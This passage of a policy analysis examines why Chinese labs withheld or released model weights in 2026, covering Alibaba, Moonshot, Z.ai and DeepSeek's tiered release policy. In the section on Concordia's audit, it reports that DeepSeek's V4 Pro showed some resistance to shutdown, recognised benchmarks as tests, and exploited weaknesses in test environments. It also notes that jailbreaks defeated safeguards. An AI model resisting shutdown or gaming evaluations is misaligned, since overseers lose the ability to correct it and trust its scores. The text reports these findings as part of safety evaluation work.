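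According to Beam (2026), Qwen3.7-Max followed on 21 May, also without weights. Alibaba then launched the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus, again without weights. *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026) calls this a big departure from the company's earlier strategy. In June, AI-Radar described Alibaba as the only major Chinese developer still keeping its latest model line closed.

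Revenue explains these closures best. An image generator has little bearing on cyberattacks or pandemics, so a company worried about catastrophe would have had no particular reason to withhold one. Alibaba had also started charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* connects the closed release with the departure of several Qwen team leaders earlier in the year, which also suggests a change of business strategy.

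The safety explanation has some support, since Alibaba kept publishing smaller models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, while closing its strongest ones, as a cautious company would. But Alibaba's best models do not seem to have been unusually dangerous. When Z.ai compared models in August on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5%, while Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, scored 80.0%.

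Alibaba's handling of stronger successors is a better test of its motive. If it released a more capable model with open weights, that would be hard to reconcile with safety as the reason for closing Qwen3.7, unless Alibaba had added safeguards or rivals had released something equally dangerous in the meantime. A commercial motive would easily explain the release, because a company that is losing developers to open rivals has a reason to win them back.

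Because Alibaba kept control over access, the closures probably reduced the risk of misuse somewhat, even if nobody at the company was thinking about catastrophe at the time.

### The wait for Kimi K3's weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity. On 19 July Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs*.

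The shortage is a poor explanation for the wait. If anything, it gave Moonshot a reason to publish the weights early, because other companies could then have served the customers it was turning away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that the weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. Moonshot kept to its date anyway, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records the release on 27 July.

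Engineering is a more likely reason. Kimi K3 had a new architecture, and its weights took up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and some of the software it used to run the model, including a communication library and tools for operating AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Preparing all this for outsiders to use could easily take eleven days.

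Moonshot also had a commercial reason to wait, because it was the only seller of Kimi K3 until the weights came out, though it gained less from this once it had stopped taking new subscribers. It may also have needed time to settle terms with other hosts. The licence for Kimi K2 had only required large commercial users to display the model's name. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Kimi K3 licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

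There is little sign that safety determined the release date. Moonshot's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), advertised the model's new architecture, long context and agentic abilities rather than a period of safety testing. The wait did allow the American and British institutes to publish their preliminary test while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. But it would count as a precaution only if Moonshot had agreed beforehand to postpone the release if the result was bad.

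Political pressure doesn't seem to have changed the schedule either. In the days before the weights came out, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its models on the outputs of American ones. Lawfare reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions would be "on the table". Moonshot neither rushed to publish before sanctions arrived nor held the weights back to avoid them.

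### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai described a staged release for GLM-5.3. Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, wider access would follow, and the weights would come last. Hosted access was less restricted than this suggests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model on the day of the announcement. Z.ai screened requests and monitored the model's reasoning on its own platforms, but neither measure applies to downloaded copies. The company acknowledged that it could not control how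 people use or modify the model once the weights are public.

*GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's model card, explains that the company was worried because "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from real software flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It also completed 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within the shorter of two time limits, while GLM-5.2 completed 29.

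The surprise can only have been partial, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers a plausible explanation: Z.ai wanted a model better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended. Even so, a developer that trains a model on hacking tasks should expect its attack skills to improve somewhat, and Z.ai could have planned its safety tests before training finished.

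The length of the delay is weak evidence of caution. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to 25 August, three days early, so the delay was as long as Kimi K3's.

| Model | Hosted launch or announcement | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |

Z.ai's previous release is a better comparison than Moonshot's. TensorFeed dates the hosted launch of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* dates the page for its weights to 16 June, so Z.ai waited about eight days longer with GLM-5.3. Engineering is unlikely to explain the extra time, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and other companies already had most of the software they needed to run it.

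Revenue could partly explain the delay, which gave Z.ai an extra week as the only seller. Z.ai also gained publicity by announcing that it was holding back the weights because the model was so good at hacking. Its new licence is clearer evidence of a commercial motive. It requires any company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. A large cloud company probably has better security than a small host, yet the small host needs no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence. The clause therefore seems better designed to give Z.ai leverage over large competitors than to prevent misuse.

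Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a standard permissive licence while it was withholding the larger model's weights. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the larger model. Releasing Flash first was sensible if it was much weaker at hacking, but if it had gained most of the same skills, withholding the larger model achieved very little.

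Expected regulation is harder to rule out as a motive. The Chinese government was already considering the tiered system that Cheung and Wang describe, with closer review for frontier models. A company that ran its own security review might hope to influence the official one or make a stricter one seem unnecessary. Its staff could also have been genuinely worried about hacking.

Safety is still the best explanation for at least part of the delay. Z.ai chose to describe its own product as dangerous, which earlier Chinese developers had mostly avoided, and it could have waited another week without giving a reason. But the delay would be stronger evidence if a bad result could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the length of the hold in advance, and its model card includes capability scores and detailed notes on benchmark methods, but no results from the safety evaluations.

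It would be most useful to know whether those evaluations changed the model. If the published weights had stronger safeguards than the version subscribers used on 14 August, Z.ai used the time between the two releases to strengthen them. Users complained on the model's discussion page at Hugging Face, where people download the weights, that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2, which is some anecdotal evidence that Z.ai had trained it to be more cautious. Another user replied that the refusals were "not an issue at all" for an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques could usually get around the safeguards.

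The delay also gave defenders a little time to fix their software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400. Maintainers of widely used software can fix some serious flaws in eleven days but would struggle to get every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing cyber data

In October, Moonshot tried to make the weights themselves less useful to attackers, rather than give defenders more time. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept the model's general coding skills. Unlike a filter on Moonshot's own service, this limit still applies when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

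Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%, failing half as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of hacking ability in its open models but did not stop it.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is fairly permissive if the frontier includes closed models, because Moonshot could then publish the world's most dangerous downloadable model as long as OpenAI or Anthropic had a stronger one. DeepSeek's December policy is stricter in this respect because its baseline is the strongest downloadable model.

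The precaution probably made the model less attractive to security firms, which value good hacking skills. Z.ai had used such skills to promote GLM-5.3 two months earlier. Moonshot gave up nearly ten points on a test that these customers care about, and it had to build or adapt a second version of the model to measure the difference. A company indifferent to misuse would have had little commercial reason to do this.

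Moonshot might have had a regulatory reason. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. A less capable model could be easier to publish abroad under such rules. However, Moonshot must have chosen the training data before training the model, so it probably made the decision before the draft appeared. It could still have heard about the proposal in advance, since regulators may be in close contact with the laboratories, as Irene Zhang suggested.

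It would help to separate these explanations if we knew when Moonshot decided to remove the data and what it plans to do with the unrestricted version. If it offers that version to Chinese security companies while publishing the weaker one, the export rules become a more likely motive, although a cautious company might also give trusted defenders the stronger model. If it keeps the unrestricted version only for comparison, concern about misuse is the better explanation.

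Whatever Moonshot's reasons for the limit, someone with the weights could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material, and the model's general coding skills would make that easier. This would probably take more data, computing power and expertise than removing refusals. An attacker could instead download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained to find software flaws and released two months earlier.

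## DeepSeek's commissioned audit and release policy

The precautions that Moonshot and Z.ai took each concerned a single model. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek went further in one respect by writing general rules for when it would withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek had also paid Concordia AI to audit its flagship model, and Concordia AI had published the audit eight days earlier.

### Concordia's audit of V4 Pro

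Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests of V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's model. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek also agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

A company that can veto an audit's publication can commission several audits and release only the flattering ones. DeepSeek gave up its veto and so accepted some risk of bad publicity. A company indifferent to catastrophe would have had little reason to do this unless a law or a customer demanded an audit. The risk was probably modest, though, because the model had been out for about three months, long enough for DeepSeek to test it privately and see how others judged it.

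Concordia ran black-box tests, sending requests to the model through an API, the interface that other programs use, and judging the responses without examining the model's internal workings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and Concordia ran them with and without extra guardrails. It compared the results with those from April's V4 Pro, two leading open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and a leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

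In all five areas, V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences, skills useful for making both medicines and weapons. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had limited ability to escape human oversight but showed some resistance to being shut down.

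These results support the view that V4 Pro 0813 added little risk, since anyone could already download Kimi K3 when V4 Pro 0813 came out. The safeguard results were worse. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, and made it at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But people who download the weights do not get the guardrails. FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in an earlier test that Stan cites.

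Black-box testing does not cover further training to remove refusals, an attack that is especially important for open weights. Thinking Machines had tested versions of Inkling altered in this way. Concordia also warns that V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising some standard benchmarks as tests, so it may behave worse in ordinary use than its scores suggest. The model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia checked the logs for such shortcuts and found few exact cases, but thought the tendency deserved attention.

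The audit came too late to affect the model's release. Concordia compared the model with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, so at least some of the testing took place after 13 August, the date in the DeepSeek model's name. Tencent, by contrast, had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan notes. A late audit can still warn users and help improve the next model, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek would have held back a dangerous model. The audit is still a clear change from 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly kept its own evaluation of frontier risks private.

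### The release policy step by step

DeepSeek posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency section of its website on the evening of 3 December. The document was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 that gives no reason for the removal. Users had saved copies, and several journalists had already described the contents. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts.

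DeepSeek first reaffirms its commitment to open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, and let organisations keep their data on their own systems. It then sets conditions for releasing each model.

DeepSeek offers its models through two channels, a hosted service and downloadable weights, and the policy treats them separately. Approval to host a model therefore does not extend to its weights, as ChinaTechNews points out. For either channel, DeepSeek assesses the model in four domains:

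- Cyberattacks, especially on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, including help with designing, obtaining, releasing or spreading a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or influencing important decision-makers.
- Loss of control, including a system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

In each domain, the evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must test the model without server-side guardrails.

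DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and gives it a tier in each domain.

| Tier | How the model compares in that domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
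| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will favour protective measures that keep working after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be one candidate.

A red-line analysis assesses how close a release would come to an unacceptable level of danger. DeepSeek bases its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote. 观察者网 reports that there are five kinds of red line across the four domains, and that these red lines define a risk by where people can use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities it would give them. Concordia therefore both helped write the standard and audited the model. That makes it well qualified to apply the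 standard, but a second auditor would be more likely to notice the standard's faults.

DeepSeek also records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative increase partly addresses the objection that many small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

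A new ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights for any model rated L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

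DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card must state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the domains covered, summarise the results (including those of any outside evaluation), and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. This goes well beyond DeepSeek's earlier release documents and its 2024 pledge's general promise to tell the public about risks.

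### An invented model

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is excellent at hacking but unremarkable in the other domains. The scores here are invented, and each stands for the results of many tests.

| Domain | New DeepSeek model | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 74 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 58 | 65 | 78 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 66 | 75 | L1 |
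| Loss of control | 55 | 62 | 77 | L1 |

DeepSeek's policy rates each domain separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. The policy would not treat the new model as an ordinary release, because low scores in chemistry and biology cannot offset the high one in cyberattacks. A rule based on overall ability would, since the model's average is about 64, compared with about 67 for the strongest open-weight model.

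DeepSeek might still host the model. With server-side guardrails, the hosted version could pass its own assessment while the weights stayed private.

To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to complete a red-line analysis for cyberattacks. The analysts might consider a criminal gang with little hacking expertise that runs the model on its own machines to attack hospitals. If the model could complete the attack in tests without guardrails, there would be no safety margin and DeepSeek should not release the weights. If it repeatedly failed at an essential step, the analysts might find a sufficient margin and the committee could approve the release. An L3 rating therefore does not rule out release, even when a model is better at hacking than any closed one.

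DeepSeek could also try to make the model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new version that scored 77 would be L2, while one that scored 70 would be L1 in every domain and could go through the ordinary assessment.

### Weak points in the tiers

A model can become easier to release without changing. Suppose DeepSeek keeps the original version private for a few months, and in that time a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 84 in cyberattacks and the best closed model reaches 90. DeepSeek's model, still at 82, would drop from L3 to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. This might happen soon, because open-weight models follow closed ones closely.

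The marginal-risk argument partly justifies this, but it makes the strictness of DeepSeek's rule depend on its least cautious competitor. The policy would work much better if every leading developer adopted it, because no one could then publish a record-breaking open-weight model without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk could show a dangerous trend, but accounts of the policy mention no cumulative limit that would stop an L1 release.

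By Concordia's comparison, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been L1 in every domain. The policy would have allowed its release after an ordinary assessment, so adopting the policy constrained DeepSeek little while its models trailed the best open-weight ones. But DeepSeek also committed to taking more care once its models took the lead, which sets at least a relative threshold in advance.

Comparing models by capability is a better way to assess the risk of misuse than the risk of loss of control, because a less capable model might be more inclined to resist correction than a stronger one. DeepSeek says it tests for such tendencies, but Yicai Global and TechNode describe the tiers as comparisons of capability, so a model that has them could still be rated L1 for loss of control. DeepSeek would then hold it back only if it failed the ordinary assessment.

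ChinaTechNews points out that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Someone has to decide how large a safety margin is sufficient, and whether a model counts as L1 or L2 if it beats the strongest open-weight model on two cyber benchmarks but loses on three. Numerical limits have problems too, because benchmarks become outdated and models may recognise them. A sensible compromise would be to publish the tests with a provisional threshold for each, and explain any departure from them.

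Judgement is also more vulnerable to commercial pressure. Some committee members come from the product and operations teams, which may want a launch to go ahead, and the policy does not require outside members. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep the teams that evaluate models strictly separate from those that manage releases. This should help give the committee good evidence, but the committee may still overrule the evaluators' advice. 刘 notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

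Outsiders may find these decisions hard to check. DeepSeek promises a summary in the model card but does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for an L3 model. It has good reason to keep some details secret, because an account of where a model fails at making a pathogen could help someone overcome those failures. It could instead show the full analysis to an auditor on terms like those it gave Concordia. Anyone could test the weights after release and discover that DeepSeek had chosen the wrong tier, but by then it would be too late to withhold them.

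The promised tests also have a gap, because they leave the model's trained-in refusals in place. Reports of the policy mention no requirement to test a version trained to stop refusing.

DeepSeek's licence is unlikely to make up for these gaps. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy, but ChinaTechNews says the company mainly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

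DeepSeek's removal of the document also matters, because much of a published policy's force comes from critics being able to quote it. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error. But unless it restores the text or confirms that the policy still applies, it can answer a complaint about a later release by saying it had withdrawn the rules.

### Did European law prompt the policy?

DeepSeek may have written the policy partly to satisfy European regulators. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. DeepSeek uses the same terms, and its four domains closely resemble the EU's list of risks. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy addresses risks from models' "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, which is also close to the Act's wording.

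The promised model cards fit this explanation. They are to include the provider's identity, the architecture, the number of parameters, the distribution channels, the licence and how DeepSeek handled personal information in the training data. A regulator might ask for all of that, but a developer worried only about pandemics and cyberattacks would not need all of it.

A company that wanted European officials to take its audit seriously also had good reason to choose Concordia. Concordia called its report a systemic risk assessment. Earlier in 2026, the European AI Office had selected it as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators for this class of model, though the invitation was not official approval.

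The same features also have a Chinese explanation. The red lines that DeepSeek borrowed from Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory cover the same four domains, so DeepSeek could have adopted the list without reading European law. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports an opening passage in which DeepSeek treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as two names for the same thing and does not mention the EU. Researchers in China and Europe follow many of the same debates, so shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a legal motive.

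European law most easily explains why DeepSeek would want a written risk assessment, detailed documentation and an outside evaluation. It less obviously explains DeepSeek's attention to downloaded copies. A company that wanted only paperwork could have tested its hosted service, where guardrails would have improved the results. DeepSeek instead allowed Concordia to publish results from tests without guardrails and promised to run similar tests itself.

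EU compliance is plausibly part of the explanation, though DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed this. If European law required the audit, the audit would be much weaker evidence that DeepSeek worries about catastrophe. Decisions that the law leaves to DeepSeek would be more informative. For example, it could withhold the weights of a model that European rules would let it publish, or apply the policy to a model it does not offer in Europe.

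Alibaba and Tencent changed their approach around the same time as DeepSeek. 观察者网 notes that both had recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. The companies might have all acted at once because they expected the same regulation, or because their models had all become more dangerous.

### The open release of early December

DeepSeek open-sourced code from DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. It had already used this code to serve V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) dates the release to 1 December, two days before the policy appeared, so the release does not test the policy.

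This release was inference code, not model weights. 崔 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* that weights contain the abilities a model gained in training, while inference code affects how efficiently hardware turns those abilities into a service. The policy covers weights and hosted services, so publishing the code would not have required a tier or a committee vote even if the rules had been in place. More efficient code could make a downloaded model cheaper to run, for an attacker as well as a hospital, but it does not give the model new abilities.

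The next model whose weights DeepSeek publishes will be the first real test of its policy. If that model is weaker than the best open-weight model in all four domains, the policy requires only an ordinary assessment and a fuller model card. The ethics committee must vote only if DeepSeek wants to publish a model that matches or beats the best open-weight model in at least one domain.

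## Commercial and state reasons for publishing weights

DeepSeek's policy puts conditions on open release but keeps it as the company's normal practice. A developer can have good business reasons to publish weights without having any view about catastrophic risk, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage publication. If these motives are strong enough, companies would publish their weights whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so publication would be poor evidence of what they believe about it.

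### How free weights bring in money

A company that publishes a model's weights stops being the only seller of a model that may have cost a great deal to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a leading open-weight model in 2026. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that figure excludes the cost of training its base model, V3.

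The first reason to publish weights is that free models attract users. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, which found that Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads on Hugging Face, and outsiders have built more than 200,000 variants of them. Download counts overstate use, because a company that downloads the same file to fifty servers may add fifty to the total, but they still suggest very wide interest.

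Openness also helps a Chinese company win customers who would not trust its hosted service. A customer who runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send its data to China. Z.ai's main model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek R1 changed its leaders' minds, according to Li Zixuan, the company's director of product strategy. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li told ChinaTalk, in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. Li added that Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market, because people there would not accept a Chinese company's API.

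Some of these users later pay. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for the computing power to train and run it, which Alibaba sells. Alibaba reported that its cloud revenue rose 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and that AI-related revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth to developers who build on Qwen. That is plausible, but the 34% covers all of Alibaba's cloud customers, so it can't be used to tell how many of them came for Qwen.

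Moonshot and Z.ai have no large cloud business to support in this way. Tsai has said that companies which only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones. Such companies can sell their own hosted service, or use their licences to claim a share of other hosts' revenue. They may also find customers among companies that adapt their models. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave the example of a start-up that trains Kimi K2 into a specialised legal agent. Yang did not think publishing the weights helped Moonshot improve the base model.

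Others think outside improvements matter more. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, compares the country's developers to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's public work. "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share," Lee said. This explains why Chinese companies as a whole benefit from openness better than it explains why any one of them takes part, since a company could learn from its rivals' releases and keep its own weights private. Chipmakers' work may be a better example of an outside improvement that helps the developer directly. Cheung and Wang note that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once its weights are public, which gives the developer more hardware to choose from.

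A good reputation also helps a company hire, so the cultural and commercial motives for open release are hard to separate. In 2024 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. Webster thinks that other start-ups learned from DeepSeek's sudden fame how much open release could help them attract investors and staff.

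### The shortage of chips

A company that lacks the chips to serve all its customers can let other hosts run its model and keep more of its own chips for training the next one. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Webster also lists the shortage as one reason for openness.

Kotasthane and colleagues disagree, arguing that Chinese cloud companies have had spare capacity for running models and that a shortage would produce the opposite pattern of releases. Alibaba has the most chips in China and has also published the most model weights, while some start-ups with far fewer chips first tried to keep their models closed.

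Events in 2026 fit the shortage explanation better than this suggests. Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of launching Kimi K3, whose weights it had promised to publish, and Alibaba was the company that closed its best models that spring. Kotasthane and colleagues also mention pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise AI computing prices, which would be odd if there were a glut. Even if there is spare capacity, a start-up may not be able to afford it. But a shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta published Llama's weights while owning one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips.

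### Disagreement inside the companies

Openness makes commercial sense for these companies, though not everyone in them agrees. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts a conversation in May 2026 in which technicians at Moonshot told a visitor that the research team favoured open weights because of what openness let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. As the technicians described it, neither team's reason concerned safety. This is slight evidence about Moonshot, since a few technicians may not know what their executives discuss. But if people at the company had been arguing about catastrophic risk, the technicians would have had an obvious reason to mention it. Five months later Moonshot was removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so either the company's thinking had changed or the technicians had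 heard only part of it.

Alibaba had a similar dispute. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The managers seem to have prevailed with Qwen3.7. On 19 July, however, Alibaba said that Qwen3.8 would be open, and by mid-August it was again publishing weights for its most powerful line, according to Webster. According to The Strategist, Alibaba probably changed course because Xi Jinping had praised openness in a speech two days before the announcement. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 the day before the speech is at least as good an explanation.

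The reversal on Qwen3.8 makes it even less likely that Qwen3.7's weights were withheld for safety reasons, although Kimi K3's release had by then made withholding Qwen3.8 less useful.

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, Yang said that it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it, but that laggards might publish theirs. If Yang was right, a Chinese developer that overtakes all its competitors has a commercial reason to stop publishing weights just when a cautious developer would have a safety reason. Withholding a record-breaking model would then be weaker evidence of concern about safety than it seems. Moonshot did publish Kimi K3.1 Pro while it led open-weight developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had stronger models, so Moonshot may still have counted as a laggard by Yang's standard.

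### Why the government supports openness

The Chinese state encouraged open source before modern language models existed. The slogan "open source and openness" dates from the 2017 national AI plan, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 urged institutions to publish their code. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the party or the state was involved in DeepSeek's R1. They think the worldwide response to R1 then persuaded officials that open models were a source of influence abroad.

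The government gains prestige from open models because they show that China can compete. It also gains from the spread of Chinese technology in poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally" accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

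Security is another motive for publishing weights. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline and train it on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. A closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in the country but leave its users dependent on that company. The United States restricts chip exports to China, but it has no equivalent legal power over the weights that Chinese companies publish.

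Government money reduces the cost of giving models away. Provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China. With so many competitors, a company that charged for an average model would have struggled to find buyers, so some developers may have published their weights because doing so lost them little revenue.

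### What Xi Jinping said in July 2026

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and many commentators took this as an endorsement of open-weight models. Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The line came in the first of Xi's four points on international AI development, and in the second he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

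It isn't certain what Xi meant by either phrase. The Strategist points out that official media have applied the slogan about openness to research, data sets and chip designs as well as models, so Beijing could restrict the weights of its best models without contradicting the speech. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the conference also asked governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property, which leaves room for closed models.

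Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that the speech does not clearly show concern about AI systems with their own goals. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

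A developer reading the speech in July would have found political cover for publishing weights, no instructions on what to test beforehand, and some warning that such instructions might follow.

### The safety governance frameworks

The government's broadest guidance on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, drafts it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The first version appeared in 2024 and the second in September 2025. The committee issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网.

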